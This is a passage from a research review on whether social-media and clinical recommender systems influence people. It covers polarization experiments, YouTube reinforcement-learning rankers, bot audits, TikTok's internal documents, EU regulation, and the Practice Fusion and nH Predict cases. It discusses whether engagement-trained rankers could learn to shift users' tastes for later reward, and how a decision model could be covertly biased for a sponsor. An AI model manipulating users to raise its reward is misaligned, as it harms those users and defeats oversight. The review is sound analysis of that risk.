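The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more than its own control group. Afterwards, the group that saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and the group that saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17), but the two results come from separate groups and are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts cause hostility.

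In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sad, by about 4. Those effects had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so people can respond to a change in ranking without being aware of it.

### Five friendlier feeds

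Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own:

- One moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
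- One replaced political posts with others that broke stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

Across the 9,386 participants, the new feeds reduced an index of affective polarization by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, because they felt both warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The second and fifth algorithms had the largest effects, of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

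This result is not very secure on its own. The researchers planned to examine ten main outcomes. If none of the algorithms had an effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would still pass the usual 5% test about 40% of the time. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed from the rest. The result is supported by the fact that all five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction, and that Piccardi and colleagues had already found a reduction with a similar method.

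### Why the results differ

| Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | 3 months | None detected |
| A third fewer like-minded posts, Facebook (Nyhan and colleagues) | 3 months | None detected |
| Algorithm on, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | Views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; affective polarization unchanged |
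| Algorithm off, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Fewer hostile posts, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 7 days | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| More hostile posts, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 7 days | 2.48 degrees colder |
| Five new rankers, three platforms (Stray and colleagues) | Up to 6 months | Affective polarization 0.027 standard deviations lower |

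The two studies disagree less than they seem to. An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is about as large as the estimates that Nyhan and colleagues treated as indistinguishable from zero. A newspaper could report one study as "feeds don't polarize" and the other as "feeds can depolarize" even though their estimates are almost the same.

The experiments also differed in how much potentially relevant content they changed. Politics made up only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw in 2020, so most of the like-minded posts that Nyhan and colleagues pushed down were not about politics. Uncivil content fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or about one post a day. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Hostile political posts made up about 11% of the average feed before the experiment, and the extension removed nearly all of them.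 The two studies define bad content differently, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in how much they reduced it is large.

Some attitudes are easier to change than others. Gauthier and colleagues asked about Trump's legal troubles and the war in Ukraine, which were in the news at the time and on which many people had perhaps not settled their opinions. Feelings about the two parties are older and more rigid. Nyhan and colleagues also asked about issues and candidates, but in the weeks after a contentious presidential election, when, they suggest, opinions may be especially hard to change.

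Adding content may have a larger effect than removing it. Nyhan and colleagues raise this possibility and explain that, for ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it. Piccardi and colleagues found that a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% reduction, which fits the idea, but their intervals are too wide to confirm it or rule it out.

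Experiments may also find weak effects because exposure is short. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) bases that finding on experiments with YouTube recommendations. Stray and colleagues group these experiments with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to everyday use. The YouTube experiments are reasonable evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations quickly radicalise people, but weak evidence about the effects of watching for years.

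### A reminder to go to sleep

The experiments so far examined how people responded to a feed, but on real platforms the recommender also responds to people. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied both responses on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users.

In spring 2022 the app recorded 28 celebrities telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users between 1 and 5 a.m. for one week. The bonus stopped once a user had received one of these reminders. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

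During the campaign, users eligible for the bonus spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think that the app had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content and rarely showed them such videos, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. On this explanation, the recommender learned from those users' responses to the reminders and then chose more entertainment for them. In the following weeks their feeds did contain more games, anime, sport and celebrity videos and fewer videos on books, cars and farming. The categories that gained most were generally those that had appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment.

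This explanation is plausible, but the changes in the feed look small compared with the changes in behaviour. Games, the category with the largest relative gain, rose from about 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%. Users also watched a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category. The recommender may have become better at choosing within each category, or people may have come to want more videos. The data on categories alone can't separate these two explanations. Ashton and Franklin described this difficulty for any system that keeps learning from its users.

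The headline figure of a 93% rise in late-night use among people who received a reminder because of the bonus probably overstates the change relative to their own habits. It compares the increase with average late-night use across all users, including the third who never opened the app at night that week. Only people who were on the app at night could receive the bonus, and they presumably already used it far more than average.

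Even so, the experiment is the best evidence here of a feedback loop in a working recommender. A single change to about one of the 400 videos that a typical user receives each day was followed by weeks in which users got different recommendations and stayed up later. The experiment also shows that a short test can mislead a company. The campaign was meant to improve users' sleep, and it would have looked successful in an evaluation that only counted how many people had seen the reminders.

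### When small averages matter

The same small effect can sound large or trivial depending on the comparison. Stray and colleagues note that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so their 1.5-degree reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth. It would also undo about a sixteenth of the roughly 24 degrees of growth over those decades. The trend started some twenty years before Facebook existed, so feeds cannot be its only cause.

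The main argument for taking small effects seriously is that an experiment on individuals misses much of a platform's effect. When researchers change one person's feed, her friends still see the old one and share what they find there. Politicians and journalists keep writing posts that suit the old algorithm. If a platform changed everyone's ranking, people who felt less hostile might share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists might change their tone to keep their audience. Comparing treated users with a control group also misses any effect that reaches both, such as when a story spreads on X and then leads the television news. Stray and colleagues' extension also worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones.

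These are good reasons to think the total effect is larger than the experiments measured, but no experiment has shown how much larger. Some evidence weighs against a larger effect. If influence built up steadily over the years, one might expect long-standing Facebook users to respond differently from newer ones, and Nyhan and colleagues found no sign of that. Effects can also fade, as the increase in late-night viewing did.

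A small average effect can still involve many people. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), puts the number of American adults who say they use X at 54 to 55 million. Most of them already use the algorithmic feed, so Gauthier and colleagues' effect should not be applied to them all. If 24% used the chronological feed, as in the experiment, and all of them switched, a change of 5.5 percentage points would mean about 700,000 more people who consider the Trump investigations unacceptable. This is a rough upper estimate, since the participants were all active users and occasional users would probably change less. It is also not an estimate of changed votes, because the experiment found no change in partisanship.

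An average can also hide larger effects in a few people. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 12 people in 100 moved by a full standard deviation and the other 88 did not move. Effects in opposite directions could also cancel out, giving an average of zero even though people changed.

Comparing subgroups helps only if researchers can guess in advance who is susceptible. Nyhan and colleagues' 272 comparisons make it unlikely that Facebook's like-minded posts had large effects on, for example, conservatives or people with little political knowledge. They are weaker evidence about people whom no survey question identifies, such as someone who is lonely that month. Such people may also be rare among volunteers, who in the Meta experiment had to see an invitation, agree to take part and complete several surveys. However, the participants used Facebook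 more than average, which makes them better subjects in one respect.

### Did the rankers learn to do this?

Feeds can influence what people think, but these experiments do not show that any recommender learned to influence people because doing so increased engagement. In the re-ranking studies, researchers chose the direction of the change. Gauthier and colleagues tested a live algorithm, which both raised engagement and shifted opinions. This could have happened because X's ranker had learned to make users more conservative, since conservative users were more engaged, or because it simply promoted popular posts that happened to lean conservative.

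The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, prefers the simpler explanation that the change in attitudes is a by-product of competition for attention. Posts in the algorithmic feed had received about five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, which fits his view. Elon Musk's preferences are another possible cause, since he already owned the company when the experiment took place. However, the experiment came about a year before he endorsed Trump, and earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before he bought the company.

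A ranker could learn to polarize people only if polarized people produced more of the behavior it was rewarded for. The re-ranking experiments tested this only partially and found little sign of it. Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in time spent, likes or reposts when they made people feel warmer or colder towards the other party. Hostile posts also attracted no more engagement than other political posts, though political posts attracted more than non-political ones. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the friendlier feeds reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. On X, a ranker rewarded for time spent would therefore apparently have been rewarded slightly for using the friendlier feeds. These figures combine people's immediate reactions to the posts with any effect of their changed attitudes, so a small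 long-term reward for polarizing users could still exist.

The results also do not show that users would object to the influence. Someone who changed her mind about Ukraine after seven weeks on the algorithmic feed might feel misled, or might feel that she had finally heard the other side. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in life satisfaction, but a person can be satisfied with her life and still resent being steered. Users may not welcome influence even when researchers consider it good. Stray and colleagues' participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media with the new feeds, especially those who received added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

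Giving people control over their feed is one way to learn what they want. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a small news recommender for 102 people and let half of them adjust the topics and political slant it used. Compared with users who could only vote articles up or down, users with these controls were more likely to move towards milder articles if they started with extreme ones, and somewhat more likely to move towards more extreme articles if they started with milder ones. The study was far too small to show what most users prefer, but it suggests that a feed designed to make everyone more moderate would go against some people's wishes.

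## Audits and company records of recommenders in use

Training can teach a recommender to change its users for later reward only if later results count towards its score. Companies' own papers show that some very large platforms meet this condition. It is harder to find out whether any recommender has learned to change users in this way.

### What production rankers earn reward for

In 2019 YouTube's ranker still scored each video by its predicted immediate engagement. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a test on live traffic in which Google researchers compared this ranker with a version trained to maximise a user's total engagement over a period of days. Both versions had the same inputs and neural network structure.

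The system used SARSA, a learning method that estimates how much reward will follow an action if the system keeps choosing roughly as it does now. The estimate includes any extra viewing from a taste that a recommended video creates. Plans with several coordinated steps, such as polarising viewers first and pleasing them later, are harder for the method to find, because it scores the first step by what the system would currently do next, which may not include the later steps. Repeated retraining could still build such a plan gradually.

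YouTube has since put long-term training into regular use. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system deployed there that uses predictions of users' short-term behaviour to choose lists meant to maximise long-term satisfaction. The YouTube ranker that Wang and colleagues described in 2026 also estimates long-term value. Less is public about Facebook, but a 2018 company paper on Horizon, its reinforcement learning platform, describes using it to decide which notifications to send. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that X has been switching to a recommender based on its Grok model, but changing the architecture doesn't necessarily change the reward.

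"Satisfaction" in such papers usually means a formula. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022), which describes a system on a real short-video platform, gives the reward for showing a video as

r(s, a) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ.

Each v is a kind of feedback, such as play time, a like, a share or a comment, and each w is its weight. The engineers set the weights by analysing how each kind of feedback relates to the time users later spend in the app, so "satisfaction" here is close to a forecast of future use.

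Suppose a comment has a weight of 6 and a like a weight of 1, because people who comment tend to spend much longer in the app afterwards. A video that provokes one in ten viewers to comment scores an average of 0.6 per viewer, while a video that four in ten viewers like scores 0.4. Even a ranker trained only to maximise immediate reward would favour the first video, so a company can build its interest in long-term use into the reward without training the ranker to maximise long-term use directly. However, the weights reflect only correlations. If heavy users both comment more and return more, provoking other people to comment may not make them return.

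A ranker that optimizes for long-term engagement can also outperform a short-term one without changing anyone's tastes, for instance by placing an appealing video early so that the user doesn't leave. The two versions in YouTube's live test differed mainly in how far ahead they optimized, so Google could have checked whether tastes had changed by giving both groups the same recommendations for a few weeks afterwards and comparing what they chose. No platform seems to have published such a comparison. Luo and colleagues' experiment with bedtime reminders comes closest, but it doesn't separate changed tastes from better guesses about them.

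### Bots with borrowed viewing histories

Earlier evidence was mixed on whether some people watch extreme videos on YouTube because of its algorithm or because of their own preferences. Bots that blindly followed recommendations received ideologically slanted videos, which suggested that the algorithm was responsible. But studies that tracked real people for months found that, on average, they did not watch more radical videos over time or as a session went on, and that their YouTube viewing closely matched what they looked at elsewhere.

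Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined bots with real users' viewing records. They chose 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from a representative American panel of desktop users. Of these, 32 were centrist, and the other 93 came from a group whose news viewing was mostly far-right. That group made up only 1.12% of all histories.

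Four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos of each history, so YouTube had the same viewing data on all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 there, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories because YouTube's recommendations vary even for identical accounts.

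On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bots that copied real people. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right viewing in the history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by its channel's political leaning, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. In their regression, every 30 far-right videos in the first half of a history widened the gap by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. The regression explained only 3% to 7% of the variation, so individual recommendations could differ greatly from the average. A separate experiment on far-left viewers gave similar results.

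The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched either 30 or 120 far-right videos, then switched to videos from a centrist user's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist ones, regardless of how many far-right videos the bots had watched. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially for bots that had watched 120, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. A user who wants to leave a topic can therefore change what YouTube recommends, but at first she has to ignore many of its recommendations.

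This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 did not generally pull viewers towards the far right. It is much weaker evidence about whether YouTube changes people's tastes, because bots have no tastes to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between a real history and a recommended one the user's "preference". But the user may have been choosing from YouTube's recommendations for years, so her preference may partly reflect YouTube's earlier influence. She can also pick the most extreme of 30 videos in the sidebar, while a bot picks at random or takes the first.

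A recommender that moderates people's viewing could also be influencing them. If common tastes are easier to satisfy, a ranker rewarded for long-term viewing might earn more reward by moving viewers with unusual tastes towards the mainstream. The audit was not designed to test this idea and offers little support for it, since following recommendations did not consistently lead to more popular videos.

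The findings apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm. YouTube said the changes cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%, so earlier complaints about radicalisation may have been right at the time. The experiments also predate the rankers described in 2024 and 2026. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which could have affected the results if the ranker responds differently to a person who returns every evening than to one who watches without a break.

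### What people click on and what they say they want

Engagement is a poor guide to what people want if they react to posts they would rather not see. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025). They compared the tweets that the engagement-based algorithm chose with those in a reverse-chronological timeline, and measured users' stated preferences for individual tweets.

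Twitter's algorithm selected more emotionally charged and polarising posts than people would have seen from only the accounts they followed. It did not satisfy people's stated preferences, particularly for political posts, although in Twitter's internal tests people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm.

The algorithm may have picked posts that people react to but dislike, so these results don't show that anyone's tastes changed. But they weaken the defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want. They also seem to conflict with Piccardi and colleagues' later finding that hostile posts on X drew no more engagement than other political posts. The algorithm may have changed between the studies, or it may have amplified hostile posts mainly because it amplified political posts in general.

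Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences could show people more content that reinforces what they already believe. What people say they want may also be more high-minded than what they enjoy reading, so neither clicks nor survey answers are a neutral record of their wishes.

### Compulsive use in company documents

Lawsuits in the United States have made internal company documents public, mostly about how long young people use the platforms. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares these documents with TikTok's and Meta's official risk reports. One TikTok strategy document describes compulsive use as "rampant". Another attributes the app's addictiveness to "the variability of rewards", presumably meaning that users can't tell when the next good video will come. Other TikTok documents show that a tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a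 day on the app, and that 19% of those aged 13 to 15 were active between midnight and 5 a.m.

According to plaintiffs' filings, when TikTok introduced screen-time tools, its leadership would accept at most a 5% drop in the time spent by groups such as minors and excessive users. For a teenager who uses the app for four hours a day, that is 12 minutes. An employee warned that the tools could reduce revenue because these users see advertisements. The documents show this limit only for screen-time tools, but a company that applied it when choosing between rankers would reject any version that reduced viewing by more than 5%, even if the ranker's own training were myopic.

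Plaintiffs selected most of these documents, many of the figures have no date, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to respond. Some of the numbers also conflict. According to one expert report, nearly 9 million American minors use TikTok for more than 3.5 hours a day. According to another, 10 million users, whom Chapman and Steinberg presume to be American minors, use it for more than six hours a day. These figures can't both be true of the same group at the same time.

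The court cases are also about harm to children rather than changed beliefs. The consultancy Brattle's *The Role of Operational Data in Tech Platform Liability Suits* (2026) notes that juries made awards against Meta and Google in March 2026. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* describes the two cases, one in Los Angeles against Meta and YouTube and one in New Mexico against Meta alone.

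Compulsive use and changed beliefs can occur separately. Someone may watch for four hours a night without changing her mind about anything, and another person may change her vote after a few videos. A ranker rewarded for later use could receive more reward if a user got into the habit of opening the app at midnight, whatever the user came to believe.

The documents don't show how much of the habit comes from the ranker. Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, which engineers added on purpose, also keep people on an app. Chapman and Steinberg write that the released documents have not yet given significant insight into the risks of TikTok's recommender.

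### What outsiders can't see

Outside researchers can record what a feed shows, but they usually can't see the weights in its reward, the company's tests of different versions, or what the same users would have seen under another objective. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) could give them some of this information.

The DSA requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. Platforms that about 10% of the EU population visit each month face stricter rules (Peers, 2026). They must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user, though this doesn't change what the default feed optimises. They must also assess each year how their recommenders contribute to risks such as harm to elections, minors and mental health, and take effective measures against those risks.

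The largest platforms must also give researchers access to publicly available data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study the same risks. The most useful records for studying influence would be companies' own comparisons of short-sighted and far-sighted rankers, including what users watched after the tests ended.

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated videos on some themes may harm people even when each video is within the rules, and describes a system that spreads such videos out. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates and gives limited information on what users see after the first such video. TikTok rates the remaining risk as only "Medium", citing the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. But the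 system deals with videos that don't break the rules, so that number doesn't measure whether it works.

Researchers have had trouble getting even public data from platforms. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave researchers inadequate access to this data (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Commission doesn't publish its case records either. Its decision against X became public only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it (Fabbri, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, 2026).

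By early December 2026, the European Commission's cases about recommenders had produced preliminary findings but apparently no fine. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal products and accepted X's plan to improve researchers' access to data. In February, the Commission had preliminarily found TikTok's addictive design in breach, which TikTok called "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026), published in July,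 suggested that Meta make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (European Commission, 2026), published in November, dealt with "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. The companies can reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the legal basis of the Meta finding is open to challenge.

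The Commission has since proposed a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, which would place nearly twenty new obligations on businesses that deal with consumers online. The proposal is partly a response to addictive design, and Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

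The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

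This wording does not exempt recommenders, so an owner who used a feed to deceive people into ruinous investments could fall under the ban. The ban fits less well when a ranker has learned in training to change people's tastes. It covers unintended distorting effects, but a regulator would still have to show that choosing and ordering ordinary videos was a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The regulator would also have to show what someone would have decided without the feed, and a slow change in outlook may not involve any single decision.

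The AI Act may apply more easily to compulsive use by minors, because another clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age. That clause also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Under the DSA, the Commission can instead argue that a platform failed to assess a risk or take effective measures against it, without proving that the feed changed a particular person's decision.

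## Clinical decision aids in use

Outsiders rarely learn what the owner of a feed wants it to do to people, but Practice Fusion admitted to American prosecutors what it wanted one piece of clinical software to do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, quotes the company's internal emails and sales slides at length.

### The pain alert and its sponsor

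Practice Fusion gave doctors free health-records software, which tens of thousands of them used. It earned money partly by selling drug makers "clinical decision support" alerts, which appear while a doctor is dealing with a particular patient. From autumn 2013 it discussed such an alert with an opioid maker that prosecutors call "Pharma Co. X". Reuters identified this company as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020). The company made extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive, and the approved label of its leading product reserved it for severe, long-term pain that other treatments could not control.

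The two companies first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but did not pursue it. By March 2015 the drug maker was concerned that doctors had become wary of opioids and were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion offered to help reverse this. Its slides proposed targeting patients who had never taken opioids, and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the drug maker.

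A Practice Fusion salesman estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. He told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and discuss it with the client instead. Another employee wrote that the goal was to "sell it as a study". The September 2015 proposal included a study, partly to make the deal look like a legitimate medical project. According to an internal email sent the next day, the product managers at the meeting had no interest in research, and for them "this was all about marketing".

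Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, the drug maker paid $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records, or $959,700 in all. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe the drug maker's products. By then the drug maker's director of e-marketing had already proposed changes to the alert, including a box for doctors to tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing these drugs, approved a draft that listed them as a treatment option.

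That same month the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, published new guidelines on opioids for chronic pain. The guidelines advised doctors to prefer other treatments and, if they did use opioids, to begin with immediate-release ones at the lowest effective dose. People at both companies who were designing the alert read the guidelines but incorporated none of the recommendations.

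The alert went live in July 2016 and had three parts:

- The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
- The second suggested a longer questionnaire about pain for patients who had a chronic pain diagnosis or had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months.
- The third told doctors to make a treatment plan if a patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

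The third part included a menu of nine options. The menu listed opioid therapy, with extended-release opioids named in brackets, as prominently as physical therapy or acetaminophen. A patient who scored 4 for a sprained ankle in May and 4 for a toothache in July would have triggered this menu.

### How much it changed

The alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients by the end of November 2016, and about 230 million times by the time it was removed in spring 2019. The forecast of 2,777 extra patients was about one in every 2,700 of the patients the alert reached in its first five months, so the alert needed very little influence over each doctor to meet it. Bioethics Today's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites a study in which clinicians ignored between 49% and 96% of safety notifications. Even if doctors had dismissed the pain alert more often than that, it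 could still have been a good investment for the sponsor.

Practice Fusion admitted that the alert led to additional prescriptions, and that clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The published statement gives no figure for the difference. The comparison is weak evidence that the alert caused it, because the alert's second and third parts appeared only for patients with pain, and doctors who see more of these patients presumably prescribe more opioids anyway. In December 2016 the company told its sponsor that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert's launch, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from other changes. Practice Fusion's crime was taking the payment, so its guilt did not depend on the alert's effect on prescribing.

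At the same December meeting, Practice Fusion reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the worst result for any treatment it compared. Doctors may have given these drugs to the patients in most pain, so the figure doesn't prove that the drugs worked less well, but it gave little reason to keep promoting them. A lawyer for the drug maker considered pausing the program and asked for materials to review. Practice Fusion sent materials that left out the commercial purpose, and the alert ran for over two more years.

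### One admission, thirteen allegations

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* divides the agreement into criminal and civil parts, which carry different weight as evidence.

In the criminal case, the company admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from the opioid maker in return for using its own software to influence prescribing. It agreed to pay a $25.4 million fine and forfeited nearly $1 million. Prosecutors charged it with two felonies but deferred prosecution on conditions that included publishing documents about the scheme and having an independent body approve any future sponsored alert.

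The civil part, about $118.6 million, settled claims that included thirteen other deals with drug companies for alerts intended to increase their sales. Practice Fusion allegedly let sponsors choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it and, in some cases, write the text. The government also alleged that the company had deceived the body that certified its software. No court found it liable for any of this. The admitted facts include that a vaccine manufacturer had also paid for an earlier program, but they don't establish that this payment was a kickback.

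### When nobody can read the rule

The pain alert followed fixed, human-written rules, such as two scores of 4 within four months, although Bloomberg Law presented the case as an example of fraud made possible by artificial intelligence. The alert was not trained and made no predictions, so it could not have learned to influence doctors. The case is evidence of how a system's owners may use it to influence doctors. A drug company thought a place on the doctor's screen, which a learned model could also occupy, was worth nearly a million dollars, and a slanted menu stayed there for almost three years.

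In an *NEJM AI* article quoted by the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), Kenneth Mandl, a physician who studies health information systems, argues that AI-based decision aids are "vulnerable across their entire development life cycle" to manipulation in favour of particular products. He also imagines billing tools that nudge clinicians towards care that earns the hospital more.

A sponsor could use a learned model to promote a drug in ways that are harder to detect than the pain alert's menu, where an investigator could see the words "extended release". Suppose a company that sells a bone-strengthening drug pays for a model that predicts fractures. The developers could train it on records from clinics whose patients break bones unusually often, so that it overestimates the risk elsewhere. Or they could leave the model alone and recommend treatment at a predicted risk of 15% instead of 20%. Either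 choice would sell more of the drug and could pass for an ordinary technical decision, and nothing in the model would mention the drug.

Such steering would probably be easier to detect than this suggests. The case against Practice Fusion rests mostly on emails, slides and a contract, and anyone who arranged to bias a model for money would probably leave similar evidence. Hospitals can also test a finished model by running it on their own past patients' records and comparing its recommendations with guidelines and known outcomes.

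The practice in Mandl's billing example is harder to police because it needs no outside sponsor. A hospital could try several versions of an alert and keep whichever brought in the most revenue. That version might steer doctors towards expensive care without anyone having designed it to or mentioned that purpose in an email. Choosing recommender systems by user retention can similarly select for influence on users.

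### Days in rehabilitation

The dispute over nH Predict concerns how an employer used its predictions. The model estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a rehabilitation unit. It belongs to naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020 for more than $1 billion. UnitedHealth uses it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people.

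The health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the model projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so a goal applied to each patient would rule out even one extra day. If the goal applied to an average, an employee who allowed one patient an extra day would have to offset it with a shorter stay for another. Staff under such a goal have a reason to follow the prediction even when they disagree with it, so their compliance would not be automation bias. The goal would also make the prediction self-fulfilling, because if payment stops on the projected day and the patient goes home, the forecast will look accurate in the records.

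UnitedHealth disputes this account. A spokesperson for Optum, the subsidiary that runs naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool only helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

The families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of their claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The case now depends on whether UnitedHealth gave its members the service it had promised, so the plaintiffs could win even if the model's forecasts were accurate. In *Plaintiffs'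 Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs say that members paid premiums for a claims-review process and got nH Predict instead. The filing opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence shortly before expert evidence was due.

The best evidence about how UnitedHealth used the tool may come from the company's files. In March 2026 the judge ordered it to hand over internal records, including any on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. As of early December 2026, the central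 allegation remains untested.

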